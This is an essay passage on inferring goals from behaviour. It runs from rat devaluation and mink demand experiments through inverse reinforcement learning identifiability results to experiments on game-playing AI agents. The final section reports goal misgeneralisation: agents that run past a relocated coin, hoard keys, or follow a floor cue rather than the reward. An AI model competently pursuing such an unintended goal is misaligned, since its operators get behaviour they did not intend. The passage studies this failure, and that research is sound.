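An experimenter can also leave the food as attractive as ever and change whether pressing makes a difference. This is *contingency degradation*. Suppose that a press has a 5% chance of bringing a pellet, and that a second without a press never brings one. The contingency is the difference between these two probabilities:

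0.05 − 0 = 0.05

The experimenter then starts to deliver free pellets, with a 5% chance in every second without a press. Pressing pays as often as before, but the rat would now do just as well by sitting still:

0.05 − 0.05 = 0

A rat that presses the lever to get food should slow down, while a rat that presses because it sees the lever should keep pressing for longer.

The free pellets also fill the rat up and keep it busy at the food tray, and either could reduce its pressing. Using two levers that earn different foods, and giving only one of the foods free, helps here too. Time spent at the tray should reduce pressing on both levers, but the loss of contingency should affect only the lever that earns the free food. The experimenter still has to check that the rat hasn't had enough of that food.

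Psychologists use these tests to define two kinds of behaviour. A *goal-directed action* depends on the animal's knowledge that the action produces an outcome and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. A *habit* is a response that the surroundings trigger whether or not the animal still values the outcome.

### When practice changes the result

Whether a lever press depends on its outcome can change with training. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that once the food had lost its value, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Similarly, in the cross-shaped maze, moderately trained rats went to the place where they had found food, while heavily trained rats repeated the turn they had learned.

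Dickinson argued in 1985 that what matters is whether a rat experiences its food supply rising and falling with its pressing, not how much training it has had. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer has that experience. The rule for delivering food can have the same effect. If one press in 20 brings a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute gets one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times gets two. But if only the first press after each minute has passed brings a pellet, both rats get about one a minute.

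On this view, rats should form habits more easily when rewards depend on the time elapsed than when they depend on the number of presses, and experiments have found this. Rats rewarded by the number of presses can also stay goal-directed through long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed less after drinking some beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions, although individual rats varied.

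A rat may also keep pressing a lever because it hasn't found out that the food has lost its value. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats and then tested them when they were less hungry. The rats pressed as much as before unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Apparently they had to learn from experience that pellets are less attractive on a full stomach.

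Illness can have a similar effect. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar water. Only the rats that then tasted it again pressed less for it. But Robert Rescorla found that rats could respond to the loss of value without a second taste.

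To explain the disagreement, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single illness, the rats did the second action less than a comparison group whose illness had come too late to put them off the drink, but they did the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again did less of the first action as well. Without that second taste, an experimenter would have called the first action a habit, although it depended on how much the rats valued the drink.

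### Habits that people did not form

If practice turns goal-directed actions into habits, more practice should produce habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce them this way.

| What people worked for | Participants | Least training | Most training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
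| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a computer task | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Sweets and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 key presses | About 8,600 key presses |
| Sweets and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 key presses | About 11,400 key presses |

The researchers devalued the shocks by disconnecting the electrodes from one wrist, the noises by removing one earphone, and the coins by announcing a stock market crash. In the food experiments, they devalued one of the snacks by having participants eat it until they had had enough. In all five experiments, participants reduced their responses more for the devalued outcome than for the other. In the first experiment, for example, they responded 74% less for the disconnected wrist and 2% less for the other.

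Extra training made no significant difference to this selectivity in any of the experiments. The noise experiment came closest to showing one, but its most heavily trained group was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the group trained half as much. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training had no effect on selectivity as if it had one. Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered study and also found no statistical evidence that more training produced habits.

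The two food experiments were attempts to repeat the only earlier study that had produced habits in people this way. In that study, people trained for either one day or three, and the three-day group was less sensitive to devaluation. But participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, so the three-day group heard this two days before the test and the one-day group heard it the same day. de Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect that this difference is minor but point out that it could explain the earlier result without any habits. On the other hand, the earlier participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and stress may bring habits out.

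These failures don't show that people have no habits, because nobody practised for more than three days, which is very little compared with years of locking the same front door. But the failures do make it harder to say what the devaluation test measures. As de Wit and colleagues point out, the test defines habits and goal-directed control only by contrast with each other. Somebody who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit, or may be bad at using what they know about the outcome.

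For instance, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues found that people respond more to signals for devalued outcomes when they have to hold other things in memory (*Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, 2022). They conclude that the memory load reveals habits. But the load could also make people lose track of which outcomes have lost their value. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports evidence that, in some earlier experiments, people's knowledge of the outcomes could have guided their supposedly habitual responses.

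The test is better at detecting goal-directed actions than habits. If an animal stops working for a food once the food has lost its value, and the controls are good, it was very probably working for that food. If it carries on, habit is only one of several possible reasons.

### What a mink will pay

Devaluation can show that an animal acts for an outcome, but it doesn't measure how much the animal wants it. Researchers who study animal welfare often need to know how much, because a cage can't contain everything an animal might like. They borrow a method from economics, increasing the effort needed to get the outcome and measuring how hard the animal will still work for it.

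Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, let 16 farmed mink push through doors to reach seven compartments. One held a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Others held a raised platform, a nest box of hay, a tunnel, toys, or new objects such as traffic cones. One was left empty to measure how hard the mink would push for extra space alone. The researchers changed the weight on the doors each week, up to 1.25 kilograms. The mink lived in the apparatus day and night, so they couldn't wait to get the same things somewhere else without pushing.

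The researchers' draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, compares the compartments in four ways. The *reservation price* is the heaviest door a mink will push to reach something. *Total expenditure* is how much it pays altogether, and *consumer surplus* is the area under a graph of visits against price. The fourth measure, *price elasticity*, is how steeply visits fall as the price rises:

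elasticity = −(change in log visits) / (change in log price)

If doubling the weight cuts a mink's visits from 40 a day to 20, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts them only to 35, the elasticity is about 0.19, which means the mink works much harder to keep up its visits. The pool ranked first on all four measures.

The researchers then locked 14 of the mink out of one compartment at a time for 24 hours, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. It rose by about 34% when they couldn't reach the pool and by 50% when they couldn't reach food. It didn't rise when they couldn't reach the nest box or the empty compartment. (The draft says that the rises for food and the pool did not differ significantly, but the statistic it gives, t = 2.47 for 14 animals, would normally count as significant. One of the two is presumably a misprint.)

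In *Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals*, Cooper and Mason point out that animals can respond to a heavier door by making fewer but longer visits and doing more on each. Someone counting visits would then conclude that a mink was giving up swimming when it was only doing more of it on each visit. Cooper and Mason prefer to compare reservation prices, which don't depend on how an animal divides up its time.

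A disturbance can't rank an animal's goals if the animal overcomes it for all of them, so measuring a reservation price requires doors heavy enough to stop the mink. At 1.25 kilograms, most mink could still reach several of the compartments, so a further experiment used weights of up to 3 kilograms and also put food behind a door. The heaviest weight the mink would push averaged 2.06 kilograms for food, 2.00 for the pool and 1.28 for toys.

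The ranking also depends on what else is available. *To swim or not to swim* (Vinke, Hansen and colleagues, 2008) reviews experiments in which mink worked about as hard for a running wheel as for swimming water. Free access to the wheel didn't reduce their demand for water, so the two probably serve different motives. *Is out of sight out of mind?* (Warburton and Mason, 2003) tested whether the sight or smell of a resource can make mink work harder for it. With these cues hidden, the mink became less keen on toys, but apparently not on the pool.

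Mink will work hard to reach the pool, but this doesn't show what they want from it. Drinking can't be the whole explanation, because mink still worked to reach the pool when researchers gave them a free bowl of water that was easy to drink from. Vinke and colleagues think mink most likely use the water for foraging, partly because the animals are especially interested in it around feeding time.

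They also question the cortisol results. A locked door might be stressful whatever is behind it, although the mink didn't respond this way to the locked nest box or empty compartment, which is good evidence against that. A more serious problem is that a later experiment found no significant rise in cortisol when mink couldn't reach the pool, even though they scrabbled to get in.

The most interesting dispute is over whether mink want to swim before they have had a pool. Mink that have never had one show no consistent signs of missing it, and in one study 14 of 40 mink with a pool never went in. Vinke and colleagues conclude in their review that swimming is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation, rather than an innate need. The fur trade helped fund this work, though Jonathan Cooper, who co-wrote the review, had also worked on the 2001 experiment. If they are right, giving an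 animal access to something in order to measure how much it wants it may create the desire.

### Changing the outcome and leaving the surroundings alone

The ground around the burrow looked different when Tinbergen's wasp returned, and a rat that starts from a new arm of a maze sees a new view. Such animals may behave differently partly because their surroundings are unfamiliar. In a devaluation test, the rat returns to the same chamber and lever, and only the value of the food has changed. Contingency degradation keeps the lever and the food the same and changes only whether pressing the lever affects food delivery. Researchers have since made comparable changes for language models. Testing how hard an animal will work by making a door heavier is less selective, since a heavier door also demands more strength, but every compartment's door gets heavier by the same amount.

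These methods still test only the outcome the experimenter has in mind. Suppose a rat had learned to press the lever for the food dispenser's click rather than the food. It would keep pressing after the experimenter had spoiled the food, and would seem to be acting out of habit. To discover the mistake, the experimenter would have to think of silencing the dispenser.

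## 2000 to 2025: What can be proved about recovering a goal from behaviour

An experimenter can always overlook a candidate goal, such as the click of the food dispenser. Computer scientists have studied an idealised version of the problem in which the observer can list every situation the agent could be in, knows where each action leads, and treats every possible way of valuing those situations as a candidate goal. Even then, some candidates fit the same behaviour, and mathematicians can prove which ones do.

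*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the order of training by starting with a policy and inferring a reward function that explains it. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that many reward functions usually fit a policy equally well.

### Three rooms

Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, stand in a row with open doors between neighbours. At each step a mouse can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room, and it earns the reward of the room it ends up in. Its *discount factor* is 0.9, which means it values a reward one step later at 0.9 times the same reward now. Wherever we put the mouse, it walks to C and stays there.

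Call the rewards of the rooms a, b and c. From A, walking to C earns b once and then c for ever, which is worth b + 9c in total. Staying in A for ever is worth 10a. From B, staying put is worth 10b and moving to C is worth 10c. Walking to C is therefore the best policy whenever

b ≤ c and 10a ≤ b + 9c

Infinitely many sets of rewards satisfy these two conditions. Here are four of them:

| Rewards of A, B and C | All doors open | Door between B and C locked, mouse in A or B |
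|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Walks to C | Has no preference between A and B |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | Walks to C | Goes to B and stays |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | Walks to C | Goes to A and stays |
| 1, 1, 1 | Could do anything, including walk to C | Could do anything |

Locking a door separates the second and third rows at once.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. If rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, this rule picks the first row. That guess is sensible, but its prediction about the locked door is wrong if the mouse quite likes A. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the same difficulty and proposes a rule for deciding which policy to use in a new setting. Such rules help engineers who need a robot to imitate an expert, but they don't identify the mouse's goal.

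### Differences that never show

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. Suppose one agent values four states at (1, 2, 3, 4) and another values them at (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Subtracting 1 from each value in the first list and dividing by 3 gives the second, so the lists describe the same incentives in different units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two agents will behave identically in every possible environment, so no experiment on their behaviour can tell them apart.

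Experimenters can even fix the size of the units by adding rewards of their own. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that maximises the sum of a known task reward and a hidden one. In that case, only a constant remains undetermined. Weighted doors similarly let experimenters measure all the mink's preferences in kilograms.

The last row of the table is a harder case. An agent that values everything equally may do anything, so no series of experiments can strictly rule out that an agent is of this kind. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only on agents that prefer some states to others. This is reasonable, but it means that the method assumes the agent has a goal, so it can't be used to find out whether a marble has one.

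### Finding a value by bisection

Amin and Singh proved that experimenters who can build any environment can resolve all the remaining ambiguity to any accuracy they choose. Their method has two stages and uses only two actions.

The first stage finds the states the agent likes best and least. The experimenter groups the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. All the pairs fit into one environment, and each environment halves the number of candidates, as in a knockout tournament. With 1,024 states, the experimenter needs ten environments to find the best one, and then runs another tournament to find the worst.

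The second stage places every other state on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In each of these states, one action keeps the agent there for good. The other is a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α, or to the best with probability 1 − α. The gamble is worth

α × 0 + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 − α

An agent shows that it values its present state at 1 − α or less if it takes the gamble, and at 1 − α or more if it stays.

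Suppose a mink likes the food compartment best and the empty one least, and that toys are worth 0.64 to it. (The figure is invented.) The experimenter sets each gamble in the middle of the range that is still open:

| Choice | Chance of the empty compartment (α) | Value of the gamble | The mink | Value of toys lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | keeps the toys | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | gambles | 0.5 and 0.75 |
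| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 | keeps the toys | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 | gambles | 0.625 and 0.6875 |

Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow it to 1/128. The experimenter can test all the middling states at once, because a policy specifies an action for every state. For 1,024 states and an error below 0.01, the experimenter needs 10 + 10 + 7 = 27 environments. The number grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the accepted error. The mink's patience doesn't affect the result, since the toys and the outcome of the gamble both last forever.

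Few experimenters can build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only put up walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. One program chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its error in the worst square was 0.27. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, almost as large as the smaller rewards. Methods that used a single maze had errors of at least 5.

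### Several agents with the same goal

Observers who can't change an agent's environment may still find similar agents in different environments. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that one agent's policy doesn't constrain how much it values being in each state, including the rewards it expects later. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues worked out exactly when observing a second agent removes this ambiguity.

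The two agents share a reward function, but the same action can have different results for each. With S states, the observer has 2S unknowns, one for the value of each state to each agent. Each combination of state and action gives an equation. The observer can recover the reward function, apart from a constant, if and only if these equations fix all but one of the unknowns (a matrix rank of 2S − 1). For 18 states the required rank is 35, and randomly generated pairs of environments reached it in all 100 trials. So did two grids that differed only in how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square, 40% in one and 20% in the other.

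These agents sometimes choose a worse action, but they do so less often the more they would lose by it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that fewer reward functions are consistent with such a policy than with one that is always optimal. If a mouse prefers C to B but sometimes chooses B, the frequency of that error would show how strong the preference is, which we couldn't learn if it always chose C.

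The method fails if the environment contains something that no agent can influence, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues proved that an observer then cannot identify the reward function by watching any number of agents. An agent that enjoys calm days and one that doesn't care about the wind will act alike as long as neither can change the wind.

This doesn't necessarily prevent prediction. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four agents under different winds gave as much information as observing any larger number would have. The recovered reward function correctly predicted what an agent would do under untested winds, but it couldn't predict what the agent would do if given control of the wind.

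### When the assumptions fail

The bisection works if the agent always makes the best choice, its reward function stays the same, and the experimenter can build any environment and see what the agent would do in every state. If the experimenter sees only what the agent actually does, one run of the second stage reveals a choice in one state. The 1,022 middling states then need 1,022 runs in each of the seven environments, so the logarithm gives only the number of environments, not the number of observations.

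AI agents are better subjects than mink in this respect, because experimenters can start identical copies of a program in as many situations as they like and can design its surroundings more freely than a zoologist can design a mink's. The other two assumptions are more problematic.

Suppose the mink takes the first gamble by mistake. The experimenter concludes that toys are worth at most 0.5. Every later gamble is worth less than that, so the mink keeps the toys each time, and the estimate rises towards 0.5 but never passes it. A preference that changed after the first choice could mislead the experimenter in the same way. Even if the mink chose at random, the experimenter would end up with a precise value for toys, because each question covers only the range left open by earlier answers, so no answer can contradict another. Repeating some of the questions would expose all three problems,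 but would require more experiments.

A dislike of gambling is harder to detect because the agent would give the same answers if asked again. A mink that refused every gamble would seem to value each middle-ranked compartment almost as much as food. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work in the field assumes the agent is indifferent to risk, although people often aren't.

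What we can infer about an agent's goal also depends on how patient we assume it is. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent goes to a square y that is 4 steps away and ignores a square x that is 11 steps away. If its discount factor is 0.8, the seven extra steps multiply the value of x by 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so y must be worth at least 21% as much as x. If the discount factor is 0.9, y must be worth at least 48% as much.

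Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that the error can be far larger. However slightly the observer misjudges the discount factor, some reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly under the wrong assumption will be almost unrelated to the true one. In the three rooms, suppose the observer thinks the mouse's discount factor is 0.89 when it is really 0.9, and considers a reward function that gives an extra 89 points for each step that ends in B and takes away 100 points on the step after. At a discount factor of 0.89, the later loss is worth 89 points now, so the two changes cancel and the observer can't rule them out. At 0.9, the loss is worth 90 points, so each step that ends in B loses the mouse a point. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the real mouse would never go from A through B to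 reach C under this reward function.

The same holds for small mistakes about where actions lead. Small errors in measuring the policy can be just as harmful, because an agent that chooses A 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one that chooses it 49.9% of the time but has the opposite preference. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) had shown that mistakes about how randomly the agent acts do no harm, at least for the standard models.

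These results describe the worst case. An observer who ruled out rewards of 89,000 points for standing in a room would avoid the worst case above. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions might help, but point out that the true one has to stay among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of the agent can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. A rough model can therefore be useful in practice, though it offers no guarantee.

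An observer can't infer both an agent's goal and its competence from behaviour alone. A mouse that heads for C in every maze may want C and be good at reaching it, or it may want to avoid C and be reliably wrong about how. Both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so no disturbance can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. An observer has to learn about competence from something else, such as how the agent came to be. Natural selection and training both tend to remove agents that reliably get the opposite of what they want, though neither does so perfectly.

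### What reliable success implies about the inside

Some theorems go in the other direction, from how well a system copes with disturbances to what it must contain. The oldest comes from engineering. The thermostat in Powers's algebra can't hold the cold room at exactly 20 degrees, because the heater would switch off as soon as the error reached zero. Integral feedback can hold it there because it adds up past errors, and that total keeps the heater running when the current error is zero.

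Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalised this in the 1970s as the *internal model principle*. They proved that a linear control system can completely cancel a class of disturbances, and keep doing so when its own parts change slightly, only if it contains a mechanism that can generate disturbances of that class. For a constant disturbance, a running total of past errors is enough. To cancel a daily temperature cycle, the controller needs a part that can oscillate with a 24-hour period.

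In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues applied the idea to the precise recovery of the tumbling rate in *E. coli*. They showed that the leading model of the bacterium contains integral feedback, and argued that any mechanism that recovers so robustly must contain it too. The chemical tags on the receptors act as the store. They model the surroundings only in a very thin sense, in that their number reflects how much attractant there is. But biologists could infer from the cell's behaviour alone that some such record existed.

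In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt similarly proved that an agent that chooses well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in that environment. Their proof extracts this model from the agent's choices by varying a change gradually and noting where the best decision switches.

A 2025 sequel by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues covers agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose we want to recover an agent's estimate of how often a sticky door opens when pushed. We give it 100 pushes and a choice of two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. If we raise k and the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 70, it acts as though the door opens about 70% of the time. The model of the environment recovered this way becomes more accurate as the agent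 becomes more competent and handles longer goals. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have such a model.

Amin and Singh's gambles have known odds, so the agent's choices reveal its values. Richens and Everitt instead assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and can infer from its choices the odds it acts on. If the observer knows neither, a single choice is ambiguous. For example, a mink that turns down a gamble on food may prefer its toys, or it may doubt that the food is there.

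### Two models of one disease

Bellot and colleagues imagined a medical AI system that shows how much uncertainty remains even when the observer knows the system's goal, which is to get the best average result. The system has learned exactly how its two treatments, A and B, work out for ordinary patients. The observer can't tell apart the five equally common kinds of patient, and sees only whether a patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1, which treatment the patient gets, and whether the patient recovers.

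A second drug now holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers under each treatment, according to two models the system might have learned.

| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Recovers at usual pressure (both models) | At level 1, first model | At level 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | 0 | B only | neither | A only |
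| 3 | 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | 1 | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B only | A only |
| Total with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Total with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The models give the same result for ordinary patients, and the system prescribes B. It would prescribe B for patients on the second drug if it had learned the first model, and A if it had learned the second. The models differ only for patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with blood pressure at level 1.

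The data do limit what the system could believe. Of all patients, 40% already have blood pressure at level 1. All of them recover with B, and half recover with A. The other 60% could all recover or all fail to recover under either treatment. B's advantage over A could therefore range from 40 − (20 + 60) = −40 to (40 + 60) − 20 = 80 percentage points. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

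The observer could rule one out if the new situation were more familiar. If 80% of ordinary patients already had blood pressure at level 1, and recovered at the same rates, B's advantage would be at least 80 − (40 + 20) = 20 points, and the system would certainly prescribe B. Bellot and colleagues prove general versions of these bounds. They also show that watching the system in several environments can narrow the range. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, they show that the observer can't rule out anything from its past behaviour.

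The range also widens if the system has learned a proxy for recovery. Suppose the system's own measure indicates recovery in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. B's advantage by the system's measure could then be anywhere from −64 to 82 points. With no known link between the two measures, it could be anywhere from −100 to 100.

Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, whatever the data. Bellot and colleagues say that a system believes its decisions are fair if it expects that each person would get the same result had they belonged to another group. They prove that no one can ever tell from its behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair, or even that it believes they are nearly fair. Its beliefs about harm are easier to narrow down. In the medical case, the share of patients it believes would recover with A but not with B must lie between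 0 and 40%.

These limits apply to an observer who has seen the system treat only ordinary patients. An experimenter could learn more by telling the system that a certain share of patients, whom it can't identify, take the second drug, and then raising that share. A system that had learned the first model would prescribe B throughout. One that had learned the second would switch to A once the share passed one third, where both treatments cure about 53% of patients. The experiment would work only if the system prescribed for the described patients as it would for real ones.

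## 2019 to 2023: The same experiments on game-playing AI agents

The theorems describe what an ideal experimenter could learn about an ideal agent. Trained AI agents are far from ideal, but they are easy to experiment on. A researcher can redesign an agent's surroundings in an afternoon, run the agent a thousand times from the same starting point, and often look up how its developers trained it. Around 2020, researchers began to use these advantages in experiments much like those on wasps and rats.

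### Tinbergen's questions for machines

The year before, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) had argued that scientists should study AI systems empirically, as biologists study animals. Iain Couzin, who researches animal behaviour, was a co-author. Iyad Rahwan, who studies how AI affects society, told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he had wondered why Couzin, a friend, wasn't studying online bots, and why only computer scientists studied algorithms.

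"Machine behaviour" (2019) pointed out that the people who studied AI systems were mostly the people who built them, and that builders tend to check whether a system does its job. A high score doesn't show how the system will behave in other situations. The paper adapted four questions about animal behaviour from Tinbergen, who moved the pine cones around the wasp's nest. For a program that trades shares, we can ask what triggers a purchase, how the program came to respond that way, why firms keep using it, and which earlier programs it descends from.

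The 2019 review "Machine behaviour" recommends, among other methods, comparing the same machine under different conditions, as a perturbation experiment does. It warns against assuming that machines resemble animals, and notes that researchers can take apart and modify an AI system more thoroughly than most living things. But its examples mostly concern effects on society, such as biased parole decisions, and it doesn't show how to infer a particular program's goals.

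### A pill on grass or sand

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) showed this in six small experiments at the AI company DeepMind, reported in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. They wrote that they had too often misinterpreted agents' behaviour because they lacked a rigorous method.

In the best known of the six, an agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. A pill at one end earns it a reward. The floor is either grass or sand, and in the standard mazes the pill is always on the left with one floor and on the right with the other. The researchers trained agent A only in standard mazes, and agent B in mazes with all four combinations of floor and pill position.

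They then picked a standard maze at random and decided, also at random, whether to move the pill to the other end. The floor stayed as it was. In a second test they varied the floor independently of the pill. They estimated these probabilities from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mazes, pill on the left | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Standard mazes, pill on the right | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
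| Pill placed on the left, whatever the floor | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill placed on the right, whatever the floor | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor that usually means left, wherever the pill is | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor that usually means right, wherever the pill is | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The description of the mazes pairs sand with left, but the results pair grass with left. One of them must be the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

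Agent A follows the floor. Once the pill's position no longer depends on the floor, the floor indicates the right position only about half the time, so A finds the pill about half the time. Agent B follows the pill and ignores the floor. Its score of 0.996 may well mean that it succeeded in every run, because the estimate includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent that succeeded in all 250 runs would score 251/252, or 0.996.

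To see why watching couldn't reveal the difference, we can write out the probability that an agent goes left when the experimenter puts the pill there:

P(left) = P(left, given the usual floor) × P(usual floor) + P(left, given the other floor) × P(other floor)

For A this is about 0.996 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, or roughly one half. For B both conditional probabilities are 0.996, so the total is also 0.996. In the standard mazes, a pill on the left never occurs with the other floor, so an observer could learn nothing about the second term even from a million runs there, and that is the only term on which the agents differ.

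We still can't tell whether A's goal involves the pill. The digger wasps kept searching when the landmarks led them to the wrong place, but in the T-maze the run ends as soon as the agent reaches either end. An agent that used the floor as a guide to the pill would therefore behave the same as one that only matched its turn to the floor. Letting A continue from the empty end might have shown which kind of agent it was.

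### Pushing an agent and opening a door

In another experiment, a tile at the start of a wide corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the far end. The agent sees only the tiles next to it, so it can no longer see that tile when it has to turn. An agent with no internal memory still went the correct way with a probability of at least 0.977. Déletang and colleagues suspected that it was storing the answer in its position, by walking along the wall on the correct side. To test this, they pushed agents to the opposite wall partway along the corridor. An agent with internal memory still went the correct way with a probability of 0.996, but the probability for the agent without memory fell to 0.107 for one type of tile and 0.004 for the other.

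They also tested whether agents fetch a key only when they need it to reach a reward behind a door. An agent trained only with closed doors fetched the key with probability 0.996 even when the door was open, much like the rats that kept pressing a lever after the food had lost its value. Another agent, trained with both open and closed doors, fetched the key nearly always when the door was closed and about half the time when it was open.

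Déletang and colleagues thought the main difficulty was coming up with the right hypotheses and experiments. A floor that changes between grass and sand is an easy confound to spot, but they didn't expect confounds to be so visible in general. They thought the same method would work on language models such as GPT-3, though it might be harder to choose the hypotheses and the changes to make.

### The coin at the end of the level

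In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

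Like the heating controller that learned to follow the wall sensor, these agents show *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. To tell the two apart, they calculate how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing one of a list of goals, and if it were following a simple rule that chooses each move based on its current situation. In a small grid, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and wandered randomly elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

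Success rates alone can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that picked at random among running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner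 of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

### Ignoring the coin or failing to recognise it

The agent's behavior when the coin is moved could reflect either its goal or its perception, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent's goal is to go right. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. Its goal may be to get coins, but it may have learned to identify them by the wall beside them, and so run to the wall. Marken's experiment left a similar question open, because the people in it might have been unable to see small errors.

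Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for it. An agent that went to the wall to find a coin should stop there or turn back. Their agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. This is good evidence that the wall wasn't its target, but weaker evidence about whether it was looking for the coin. The agent chooses each move from the current image alone, with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't find the expected place empty and then search, as the wasp did.

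They also looked at the *critic*, the part of the program that estimates how much reward is still to come. The *actor* is the part that chooses the moves. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore doesn't treat a visible coin as a sign of reward, either because it fails to recognise coins or because it has learned nothing about their value. The critic also differs from the actor, since its estimate peaks just before the wall, while the actor runs straight through.

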